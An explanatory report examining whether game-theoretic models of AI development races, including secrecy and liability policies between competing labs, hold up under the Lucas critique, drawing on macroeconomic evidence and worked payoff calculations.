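# Do game-theoretic models of AI races survive the policies they recommend?

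## What a race model assumes and what the Lucas critique asks of it

A race model of artificial intelligence (AI) is a mathematical game in which companies or states gain by developing AI sooner than their rivals but raise the risk of disaster by hurrying. Economists have studied patent races with similar tools since the late 1970s. In 2016 Armstrong and colleagues showed how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be careful, as Gan (2026) recounts in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Researchers now use such games to advise on whether labs should hide their progress and whether governments should raise the price of computing power, fine careless developers, send in auditors or arrange a joint slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth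 of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) responded in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with a model of when two competing firms would hold back.

Policy advice from AI race models usually comes from writing down a game, working out what the players will do, then changing one rule and working it out again with everything else held fixed. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas objected to a similar step in macroeconomics. He argued that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a relationship observed under the old policy may not hold under the new one. If that objection carries over to AI races, some of the advice could stop working once governments and labs act on it.

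### A race between two labs

A race model specifies the players, usually two labs or two states, along with their choices, their payoffs and an assumption about what each player knows. It also specifies a technology, in the economist's sense of a rule that turns choices into progress and danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, two firms choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (flat out), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The firms share a risk of disaster. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant rate that neither firm controls. A slow pace is harder to sustain when firms cannot see each other's capabilities. Other models are simpler. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states either race towards superintelligence or pause, and the outcome depends on the capability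 gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from an uncontrolled system and the uncertainty about the technology, all of which are taken as given.

A smaller game can be solved by hand. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play two competing developers. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which advanced one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then ended with probability 0.2 after each round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which puts language models through the same race, gives the average length as nine rounds. Unsafe development carried a private risk of a setback that wiped out the player's winnings, including the prize. This risk grew with the share of unsafe rounds,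 up to a maximum here called *p*.

Suppose that each lab picks one course and keeps to it for the whole race. Two safe labs then expect 59 points each. A lone safe lab loses the prize to its faster rival and ends with 5.4. A lone unsafe lab expects 121.6 × (1 − *p*), and two unsafe labs expect 68 × (1 − *p*) each. With *p* at 0.4 the game looks like this (own calculation from those payoffs; lab A's points come first):

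| | Lab B safe | Lab B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A safe | 59, 59 | 5.4, 73.0 |
| Lab A unsafe | 73.0, 5.4 | 40.8, 40.8 |

If lab B is safe, lab A gets 73.0 by racing and 59 by being safe. If B races, A gets 40.8 by racing and 5.4 by being safe. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and each gets 40.8, although each would have got 59 if both had been safe. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual safety is not an equilibrium, because either lab could gain 14 points by racing while the other stayed safe. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a common picture of the AI race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which disputes this picture, presents it in a similar table and warns that only the order of the numbers should be given any weight.

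The order depends on *p*. Racing against a safe rival is the better choice only while 121.6 × (1 − *p*) exceeds 59, or while *p* is below about 0.515. Racing against a racer is the better choice while 68 × (1 − *p*) exceeds 5.4, or while *p* is below about 0.921. Both labs therefore race when *p* is below the first threshold, and both are safe when it is above the second. Between the thresholds there are two equilibria (leaving aside any in which labs choose at random), one with both labs safe and one with both racing, and which one occurs depends on what each lab expects the other to do. A policy adviser could use these numbers to recommend raising *p*, the risk that a reckless lab itself bears, from 0.4 to, say, 0.6, because mutual safety would then become an equilibrium.

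### What Lucas objected to

A supermarket finds that shoppers buy twice as much coffee in the weeks when it is half price, so it decides to keep it at half price all year. Sales jump and then fall back. Shoppers had been stocking up because they expected the price to rise again, and they have no reason to once the discount is permanent. The past sales data was accurate, but it came from a time when discounts were rare, and people behave differently when they are not.

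Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made the same point about the large statistical models that governments used in the 1970s. He wrote such a model as y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)), where y is the state of the economy, x is policy and other outside influences, and ε is chance. The numbers in θ describe how people respond, for instance how much of an extra dollar they spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, then put a new policy into x to predict its effects. But θ reflects decisions people made under the old policy, when they expected it to continue. Lucas therefore wrote it as θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule in force, so that a change of rule changes θ as well as x.

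The error can be large. One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. The standard estimates treated any credit as permanent, but governments meant it to be temporary so that firms would buy equipment sooner. Lucas compared a credit that firms expect to last with one that is introduced often and always withdrawn. With a cost of capital of 14 per cent a year and depreciation of 15 per cent, introducing the temporary credit changes the stock of equipment firms want about seven times as much as introducing the permanent one. For a credit that is off for five years on average and on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. These figures are theoretical illustrations, and economists still disagree about how far the data support the critique.

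A primitive is a quantity the modeller takes as given, such as the size of the prize, the technology or the number of players. It is policy-invariant if it keeps its value when the policy under study is introduced. Economists often call such quantities "structural". *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2008) traces this usage to Leonid Hurwicz in 1962. Invariance is always relative to some set of policies. For example, a disclosure rule may leave a lab's electricity cost unchanged, but a tax on data centres plainly would not.

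No published work appears to apply the Lucas critique by name to AI race models. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (2023) invokes the critique against conclusions drawn from historical data but does not apply it to the game's own assumptions.

### Why a game is not exempt

A game theorist could answer that Lucas objected to fixed decision rules, and a race model contains none. When *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the labs in the game above compare their payoffs again, and mutual safety becomes possible as a result. Economists tried to meet the critique mainly by deriving behaviour from aims and constraints. A race model does this from the start, so it would seem to meet the critique.

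The answer is right about the players' choices, which are one part of a race model. How fast they go, how much effort they put into safety, and whether they race or pause all respond to the policy inside the model, so an adviser who lets them respond has done what Lucas asked for that part.

The players' choices rest on primitives, which the modeller holds fixed while comparing policies. In the small game, these are *p*, the points, the two speeds and the chance that the race ends after a given round. Fudenberg and Koh fix the rate at which safety research advances, and Gan fixes the share of resources that goes to research. But people set many of these quantities, and a policy can give them a reason to set them differently. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez doubt that even technology stays fixed, because firms invent with a purpose, and a change in the relative price of their inputs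 will change what they invent. This doubt applies at least as strongly to an industry whose product is itself new technology.

A race model also assumes a structure, meaning who the players are and what moves they can make. The small game has two labs and two courses of action. It has no third lab that might enter, no customer who might refuse a dangerous product, and no option of moving abroad, merging or lobbying for repeal. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all race and leave out the users and institutions around it. A policy can add players or moves, and the equilibrium of the old game may then be of little use for predicting play in the new one. Structure and primitives are not sharply separated. The number of labs is just a quantity if the formulas hold for any number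 of identical labs, but a new kind of player, such as a state that sponsors its own lab, requires a different game.

The critique applies here to the model's primitives and structure, which takes it somewhat beyond Lucas, who was concerned with expectations about future policy. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) defends a similar extension, arguing that a policy can change a model's parameters by leading people to act differently for reasons that have nothing to do with forecasts. Political scientists have encountered the same problem in game theory. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, list what a game usually takes as given, including payoffs, patience, attitudes to risk, wealth and the number of players. They use the term "quasi-parameters" for those that an analyst may hold fixed when solving the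 game but that its outcome slowly changes. In their example, a public pension lengthens lives and gives people less reason to have children, which changes the ratio of old to young. That ratio determines both how much the pension can pay and how many voters will defend it.

According to Greif and Laitin, small shifts in a quasi-parameter do not change behaviour until they add up to a critical level at which the old behaviour is no longer worthwhile. Rust warns in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* (2014) that there may be no truly policy-invariant parameters. If so, showing that some primitive could move is not enough to reject a model, because that test would rule out every model. It is more useful to know whether the primitive would move far enough to matter.

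### Four questions for each policy

For any recommendation drawn from a race model, then, one can ask:

1. What does the model hold fixed?
2. Does the recommended policy give anyone a reason to change it?
3. How large a change would reverse the advice?
4. What does the evidence show about changes of that size?

The size in the third question is the break-even response, the smallest change in a primitive that reverses the model's ranking of two policies. One can be calculated from the small game (all figures are this report's own calculations). Suppose that *p* is 0.4 and the government passes a liability law that raises it to 0.6 for any lab that races. Without the law, both labs race and expect 40.8 points. With it, two safe labs expect 59 each, while a lab that races against a safe one expects only 48.6. If the labs settle on mutual safety, which is now an equilibrium, and policies are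 judged by the labs' own payoffs, the law is better than no law.

The model holds *p* at 0.6 once the law is in force. But *p* is the risk that a setback ruins the lab, and the law gives a lab reason to shift that risk to somebody else, through an insurer or a thinly funded subsidiary. To get its own *p* below the break-even point of 0.515 found earlier, a lab must undo about 43 per cent of the increase. It then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Even a rival still at 0.6 will then race too, because it expects 27.2 points from racing and 5.4 from staying safe. If the first lab has cut its risk to 0.5, it expects 34 points and its rival 27.2, and both are worse off than if the law had never passed. Whether labs could shed that much risk depends on insurance and company law, and can't be determined from the game.

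If the break-even response is tiny, the advice is fragile even if no one has yet observed a reaction. But there may be no break-even response within the model's range. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the hazard is linear, the racing equilibrium survives even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop, so no speed of safety research within the model's range guarantees an end to the race. A response can also help the policy. If a liability law led labs to build their systems so that racing gained them less speed, mutual safety would be easier to sustain than the model predicts.

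### Wrong from the start, or changed by the policy

Lucas based his argument on the difference between the true state of affairs before and after a policy change, not on gaps between an estimated model and the true state of affairs beforehand. His critique therefore does not cover every failed prediction. A race model can be wrong before any policy changes, because labs want something other than the prize or because the danger is greater than assumed. A better model of the existing race would fix this kind of error.

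The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han shows a failure of this first kind. They set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent and fixed every other rule, so no participant could alter a primitive. They preregistered the predictions that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 and that a person's taste for risk would predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held among the 338 participants they analysed. Instead, people tended to answer an opponent's unsafe choice with one of their own, and players who had fallen behind took more risks than players who were ahead. The two-course game does not itself imply a difference between 60 and 90 per cent, since both lie in the band with two equilibria. Its fault is that it leaves out strategies that depend on the rival's last move, which Fernández Domingos and Han also find missing from many earlier race models. When they added two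 such strategies, their model reproduced the broad pattern across the three risk levels.

Outside a laboratory, the two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart. When a model is wrong, its estimated parameters take whatever values fit the data best, and those values usually change when policy does (Cogley 2008, *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*). An analyst who fitted a faulty race model before and after an audit law could therefore find that the estimated "value of the prize" had fallen even though no lab's prize had changed. By itself, a shift in the estimates is weak evidence that a primitive has changed. The evidence is stronger if the analyst can identify who had a reason to alter the primitive and observe them doing so after they learned of the policy, which is why the second question comes before any analysis of the data.

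## How the critique fared in macroeconomics

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a century of British data in which wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow applied the idea to the United States two years later, and it soon became a tool for choosing policy. The large statistical models of the time contained equations for wages and prices. An adviser could run such a model under several policies and plot the average inflation and unemployment that each produced. The resulting curve suggested that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting somewhat more inflation.

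In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that inflation would stop affecting employment once people came to expect it, because workers and firms care about their own wages and prices relative to everyone else's. Economists checked this by rerunning the statistical models, which again produced a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Lucas thought these checks were irrelevant, since the models assumed that people would go on behaving as they had under the old policy, which was the matter in dispute.

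### Lucas's example of inflation and output

Lucas imagined many sellers, each in a separate market. A seller produces more than usual when the price of their own goods seems high compared with prices elsewhere, by an amount β for each percentage point of difference. But sellers see only their own price. When it rises by more than they expected, they must guess how much of the rise is local and how much is general inflation. Their best guess is that a share θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²) is local, where τ² is the variance of local price movements and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. Averaged over all markets, this gives

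output above normal = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose β is 1 and the two variances are equal, so that θ is one half. Suppose also that inflation has averaged 2 per cent for years (own calculation from Lucas's formula, with invented numbers). In a year of 4 per cent inflation, output is 1 per cent above normal. An economist who fits a line through such years finds that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point of output. If the government then raises inflation to 6 per cent permanently, the economist uses that line to predict output 2 per cent above normal. But once sellers expect 6 per cent, output returns to normal. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, so that σ² triples, θ falls to a quarter, and even an unexpected point of inflation then raises output by only a quarter of a point.

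In this example, β comes closest to being a policy-invariant primitive. It depends on how easily sellers can store goods or move work between years, and Lucas expected it to be fairly stable. Expected inflation and θ depend on policy. Lucas noted that the estimated curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the curve's subsequent adverse shift.

The idea behind the critique was older than Lucas's work. Ragnar Frisch had argued in 1938 that only some economic relationships survive a change elsewhere in the system. In 1944 Trygve Haavelmo compared those that don't to the relationship between the pressure on a car's throttle and its speed, which tests on a flat road would establish accurately but which could break down as soon as some part of the engine changed. Jacob Marschak applied the idea to policy in 1953. He argued that past regularities are enough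 for forecasting while the structure behind them stays the same, but that a government that means to change the structure has to know what it is. Lucas credited Marschak, among others, and added a worked account of how a change of policy alters expectations and, through them, the estimated numbers. He granted that the models forecast the next few quarters well, but held that this was no evidence that they could be used to compare policies.

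### Looking for the effect in data

Most economists accepted the critique's logic but had trouble finding the effect. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues) recounts how Keynesian modellers of the 1970s and 1980s rejected it on practical grounds, as a general principle with no relevance for the models they actually ran. *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and recorded what evidence each one offered. Virtually none of it supported the critique. The paper's own illustration, on the demand for money in Britain, used a test of "super exogeneity", in which the economist finds a policy process that has clearly changed and checks whether the equation for private behaviour changed with it.

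The test may be too weak to settle the matter. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, used a simulated economy to examine the test and concluded that it cannot detect the critique's relevance in small samples, which are usually all that macroeconomists have.

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested models meant to answer Lucas's critique as well as the kind he criticised. They compared a backward-looking model, in which inflation and output depend only on past values, with two versions of a model derived from people who look ahead and optimise. They used United States data from 1966 to 1997 and tested for breaks in 1979, 1982 and 1987, when the Federal Reserve changed its operating procedures or its chairman. On Lucas's argument, the backward-looking model should have broken at those dates and the others should have held. Instead, the tests found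 no evidence of a break in the backward-looking model, with p-values between 0.19 and 0.66. They rejected the stability of the simpler forward-looking model with p-values below one in ten million, and that of the other version, which allowed for persistent shocks, at the 5 per cent level for every split.

This is weaker evidence against forward-looking models in general than it seems. The two that Estrella and Fuhrer used fitted the data poorly from the start, and the simpler one failed only because average inflation and output shifted. Its estimates of how people respond did not detectably change, though the poor fit would have made a change hard to detect. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data, the backward-looking model also failed (p = 0.019), though far less badly. They also warned that a model that was stable across past policy changes may not be stable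 across future ones.

In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) used a simulation to examine why a backward-looking model might survive even if people look ahead. He generated artificial data from an economy of forward-looking people and changed the central bank's rule by about as much as American policy had changed. Then he fitted a backward-looking model to the data and tested it for breaks. The critique was true in this economy by construction, yet the fitted model usually looked stable. Rudebusch suggests that the changes in policy may be small, or that policy may have only a weak effect on the fitted coefficients.

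One of Rudebusch's formulas allows a check on the second reason. It shows how the central bank's rule affects the weight of last quarter's output in predicting this quarter's. If people look ahead only a little, the weight falls from 0.92 to 0.88 when the bank moves from a weak response to inflation and output to a strong one, a change that would be hard to detect in a few decades of data. If they look ahead a great deal, it falls from 0.65 to 0.37 (own calculations from his formula and settings). The effect of the same policy change can therefore be negligible or serious, depending on how much people base their current choices on what they expect.

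Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, dispute the reassuring conclusion. The usual tests assume that the random errors in an equation have the same variance before and after the policy change. But a change of policy can alter that variance, which makes the tests much less able to detect a break. When Lubik and Surico allowed the variance to change, they found the critique relevant both in simulated data and in American data from around the early 1980s.

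The policy change in their simulation also reduces the number of equilibria, which is more drastic than shifting a coefficient. The central bank at first reacts so weakly to inflation that the economy has many equilibria, and a stronger reaction leaves only one. A policy can also change the number of equilibria in a race model. In the two-lab game described earlier, a higher private risk moves the labs from a single equilibrium into a band with two, and data from the old regime would be little help in predicting which of the two they would reach.

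### Small interventions and rare changes of regime

In 2003, Eric Leeper and Tao Zha distinguished between the direct effect of a central bank's action, which it would have if everyone's view of the bank stayed the same, and the further effect it has if it leads people to revise that view. They call an action "modest" when the further effect is negligible, which they judge by comparing the action with the bank's past surprises. People learn little from a quarter-point cut by a bank that often makes such cuts, so an economist can predict the result from past data. A long run of unusually deep cuts might persuade people that the bank has changed its aims, which would make the old estimates unreliable.

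Christopher Sims raised a different objection in 1982. As Rudebusch describes it, Sims doubted that a sudden and permanent change of rule is a realistic case to study. On this view, people already attach probabilities to the rules a government might follow, and what looks like a new regime is one more draw from that range. If so, their past behaviour already makes some allowance for the change, and relationships estimated from it should hold up better than Lucas feared. The objection is persuasive for a central bank that has tightened and loosened many times, but less so for a policy that nobody had thought likely.

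Large breaks in monetary history do seem to show up in wage data. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, studied wages and prices in Britain from 1857 to 1987 and in the United States from 1892 to 1987. They found sizeable shifts in the wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two main shifts coincided with the abandonment of the gold standard in 1914 and the collapse in the late 1960s of the Bretton Woods system, which had tied currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold. The timing does not prove that the monetary changes caused the shifts, particularly in 1914, when a war also began.

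How quickly people react also depends on who they are. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker sharply tightened monetary policy to reduce inflation. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found that the change had little direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but a substantial one on the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates. Plausibly, bond traders, whose income depends on anticipating the central bank, adjusted well before the people who set wages and prices.

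### When the parameters of an optimising model drift

To address the critique, economists built models that derive the behaviour of households and firms from their aims and constraints, much as a race model does for labs. The record of these models is therefore the closest macroeconomics comes to testing a race model.

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez fitted such a model to quarterly American data from 1955 to 2000. They first kept every parameter constant, then let one at a time drift, assuming that the model's households and firms knew about the drift and planned for it. Policy had clearly changed over the period. The Federal Reserve's estimated response to inflation was weak until the early 1970s and rose steeply after Volcker's appointment.

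The parameters that were supposed to be independent of policy moved as well. One of them governs how often firms reconsider their prices. The model uses Calvo pricing, named after the economist Guillermo Calvo, in which a random draw each quarter picks the firms that may choose a new price, with the same odds whatever the state of the economy. When the odds are held constant over time, about 9 per cent of firms are picked each quarter, so the average wait is almost eleven quarters (own arithmetic). When the odds are allowed to drift, the estimated wait shortens during the 1960s, as inflation picked up, and begins to lengthen only in the late 1970s. The degree to which wages were automatically linked to past inflation also drifted, generally falling when inflation rose and rising when it fell.

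A firm that leaves its price unchanged for two years loses little when inflation is 2 per cent and a good deal when it is 10. Real firms decide when to reprice, and the model's lottery stands in for that decision. If inflation affects the decision and policy affects inflation, the odds depend on policy and cannot be treated as fixed. Race models contain similar stand-ins. For example, a modeller may treat the chance that an inspector catches a careless lab as a constant, although the lab can spend money to lower it.

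Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez conclude that structural parameters are less structural than economists often claim, and they suggest replacing the lottery with a model of when firms choose to reprice. They acknowledge that their sample is short, that their model keeps the size of the random shocks constant, and that it does not explain why the parameters move. Letting the parameters drift does not remove the problem, because the numbers that govern the drift become the new primitives, and Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez are sceptical about those too.

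Others questioned whether policy caused the drift. Cogley pointed out that every estimate that let the price-setting parameters move held the central bank's behaviour fixed. If that behaviour had changed, the lottery's estimated odds might have drifted to compensate for the omission. Cogley and Argia Sbordone had instead let trend inflation move and held the odds constant. Their model's inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with those of an unrestricted statistical model, and it implied that a typical price lasts about four months, in line with data on individual prices. On this evidence, the lottery may be a tolerable approximation.

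Schorfheide (2008), in a second *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, estimated a similar model separately for three periods. The share of firms unable to reset their prices in a quarter was 0.78 in 1955–69, 0.57 in the 1970s and 0.79 from 1987 to 2004. The average wait to reset a price was therefore about 2.3 quarters in the 1970s and more than 4.5 in the other two periods (own arithmetic). But other parameters had changed too, and the ranges Schorfheide calculated for how output and inflation would respond to a quarter-point cut in interest rates largely overlapped across the three periods. A central bank would have received much the same advice from any of the three estimates, even though the average wait, supposedly a constant, had roughly halved and then doubled. Changes in other primitives can offset a drift in one of them, and so raise the break-even response.

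Schorfheide also gives a simpler example of a parameter that changes with policy. Economists often treat people's willingness to work as a taste that taxes should not affect. In American data from 1949 to 2003, a 1 per cent rise in the tax rate on labour income raised the estimated willingness to work by roughly 1 per cent. Schorfheide suggests that such a parameter may reflect something the model leaves out, such as changes in how much work people do at home.

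### Size and novelty in AI policy

The tests mostly concern a central bank that changed how strongly it responded to inflation. The bank had set interest rates for decades, so people could learn its habits from a long record. Many of the policies that researchers draw from race models are bigger changes and have no such record. For instance, a joint pause in Fudenberg and Koh's game cuts every firm's speed to zero. Leeper and Zha's comparison with past surprises helps little here, because there have been hardly any of the same kind.

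Lucas met this difficulty in his own example of the tax credit for equipment, which the United States introduced in 1962. He wrote that to assess the credit, an economist would have to infer what rule companies thought lay behind it, which was difficult and perhaps impossible because the policy was new. He was more hopeful about changes that a government announces as rules and that people discuss and understand, because outside observers can then work out what the people affected expect. By this reasoning, the effects of an AI law with published terms should be easier to predict than those of a series of unexplained orders, even if the law is more drastic.

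AI developers may also react faster than the average firm in a macroeconomic model, because there are few leading labs, each has a great deal at stake, and they can afford staff to follow policy closely. This makes them more like Blanchard's bond traders than his wage setters. Sims's objection suggests that their response after a law passes may be smaller, because a lab that has expected regulation for years may have already adjusted to it. The primitives measured today would then already include part of the response.

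An AI policy does not necessarily invalidate the model behind it. A small increase in an existing fine could well be modest in Leeper and Zha's sense, but a moratorium almost certainly would not be. The primitives of a race model are mostly assumptions, and there are no estimates from earlier regimes to show whether they held. Judging whether a policy would change them therefore depends largely on the second of the four questions, who would have a reason to change a primitive, whereas macroeconomists could use statistical tests.

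## Keeping capabilities secret

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, presents one of the earliest models of an AI race. It suggests that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. Where teams are hostile or capability matters a great deal, the paper proposes encouraging each team to keep what it knows secret.

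### Three states of knowledge

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value from 0 to *µ* equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 1 − *e* if a rival's system works and 0 after a disaster. The team's enmity, *e*, is 0 if it does not mind whose system works and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

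Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so *µ* measures how much capability counts compared with recklessness. If *µ* is 10, a team that drops every precaution will usually still lose to a more capable rival that takes them all, but it will always overtake that rival if *µ* is below 1.

A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but its victory becomes more dangerous. If its rival is equally safe, a team gains *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se* by winning instead of losing. Whether the better chance of winning outweighs the added danger depends on what the teams know.

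If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, which raises its expected payoff by ε*se*/*µ*. The cut also adds ε to the danger whenever that team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety.

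If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', an able team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. With two teams, a team of capability *x* wins with probability *x*/*µ*, so cutting safety by ε lowers its expected payoff by ε*x*/*µ*. The cut also lets it beat slightly abler rivals, who are easier to overtake because they are more careful. This raises its expected payoff by ε*se*/((1 − *s*′)*µ*), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*). For *n* teams, the same reasoning gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

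If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second best matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then roughly *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ exceeds *e*. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time.

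The table gives the total risk of disaster for two teams when *µ* is 2 (own calculations from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas).

| What teams know | Safety of the winner (at most 1) | Risk at *e* = 0.5 | Risk at *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ*/(*en*) | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 18.75% | 33.3% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 22.9% | 41.7% |

Under secrecy, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. Under openness, an able leader takes large risks whenever a rival is close behind. At *e* = 0.5, the winner of the secret race cuts corners 56 per cent of the time, with an average risk of one in three when it does. The winner of the open race cuts corners only 44 per cent of the time, but with an average risk of 52 per cent (own calculations). As *µ* grows, the chance that every team is weak also shrinks much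 faster than the chance that two teams are close. Extra teams always increase the danger in the open race. In the secret race, they increase it when *µ* is low but reduce it when *µ* is high, because each extra team makes it less likely that all of them are weak.

Total ignorance is the safest of the three, but labs can hardly adopt it as a policy. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to total ignorance, because the researchers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. A lab that regularly tests its own models is no longer in that position. The practical choice is between the other two, and today's labs are somewhere in the middle. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on models that outsiders have not seen, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for a lag before a firm's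 internal capabilities become visible.

### If secrecy makes rivals more hostile

The comparison between 18.75 and 22.9 per cent holds enmity at 0.5. But a team that cannot see what its rival is building may suspect the worst and dread the rival's victory more. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach. They also say that people can reduce enmity, for instance by sharing technologies and discoveries. This conflicts with their advice to keep knowledge secret, but their formulas treat secrecy and enmity as independent.

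With two teams and *µ* = 2, the risk under secrecy is (1 + *e*)²/12, where *e* is enmity. If secrecy raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would be 33.3 per cent, compared with 22.9 per cent under openness with enmity unchanged. The two policies would be equally risky if secrecy raised enmity to about 0.66, an increase of roughly a third (own calculation). Openness might also improve relations. If it lowered enmity from 0.5 to 0.40 while enmity under secrecy stayed at 0.5, the risks would also be equal.

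How far enmity can rise before secrecy stops being the safer policy depends on where it starts. When enmity starts below about 0.29, openness is already safer. When it starts at 0.4, openness becomes safer if enmity rises to 0.50, and when it starts at 0.6, enmity must rise to 0.80. When it starts above about 0.76, secrecy remains safer even if enmity rises to 1, the highest value Armstrong and colleagues consider (own calculations). The case for secrecy is therefore strongest between bitter enemies, who have little goodwill left to lose, and weakest between labs on moderately good terms.

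Armstrong and colleagues hold *µ* fixed as well. They write that little can be done about it because it depends largely on the technology, although they suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking gains little. Secrecy could still change it. The model measures capability in units of the safety tax, the performance a team gives up to make its system completely safe. If labs that hide their capabilities also stop sharing safety techniques, the tax rises and *µ* falls. With enmity still at 0.5, a fall in *µ* from 2 to about 1.81 would reverse the advice, and a safety tax 11 per cent higher would produce that fall. Smaller changes in enmity and *µ* together would also reverse it, such as enmity of 0.58 with *µ* at 1.9 (own calculations).

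However, secrecy also makes it harder for labs to copy one another, so their capabilities may spread further apart, which raises *µ*. If *µ* rose to 2.2, enmity would have to reach 0.82 before secrecy became the riskier policy (own calculation). Which effect is larger probably depends on what the labs keep secret, since a lab could publish its safety methods and still hide its progress.

### When the better team can lose

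Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one assumption and found that openness is often the safer policy. Their model has two states instead of *n* teams, and it keeps the random capabilities, the choice of safety and the enmity. The highest score is certain to win in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but here it only makes victory more likely, because research involves luck. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. When *m* is 0, each state is equally likely to win. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 60 per cent of the time if *m* is 4 and 98 per cent of the time if *m* is 40 (own calculations). As *m* grows without limit, the rule for winning approaches the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

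Luck matters most in a race between equals, where the earlier model found openness most dangerous. Two states that know they are equally capable each have an even chance of winning. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, which adds *m*ε*se*/4 to its expected payoff, while the added risk subtracts ε/2. Both therefore settle at *s* = 2/(*me*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With enmity at 0.5, they choose full safety when *m* is 4 or less, but their safety falls to 0.1 when *m* is 40 and approaches zero as *m* rises further (own calculation from Emery-Xu and colleagues' payoffs). Giving up almost any amount of safety for a slight lead is worthwhile if that lead guarantees victory, but not if the outcome depends modestly on luck.

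Under secrecy, states respond less to luck. A weak state does not know how its rival is doing, so it gambles, and luck sometimes lets it win with an unsafe system. Under openness, it may learn that it is too far behind for gambling to be worthwhile. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public information has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut corners. In their main illustration, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness is safer when *m* is below 6 and secrecy is safer above it, though the crossover may differ for other values of *µ* and enmity. When the higher score always wins, the two policies in the illustration carry almost the same risk, about 49.5 per cent (own calculation), so secrecy has almost no advantage for luck to offset.

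Players who know they are behind may not take fewer risks. In the race experiment described earlier, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players who had fallen behind took more risks, although catching up may never look hopeless in a short laboratory race.

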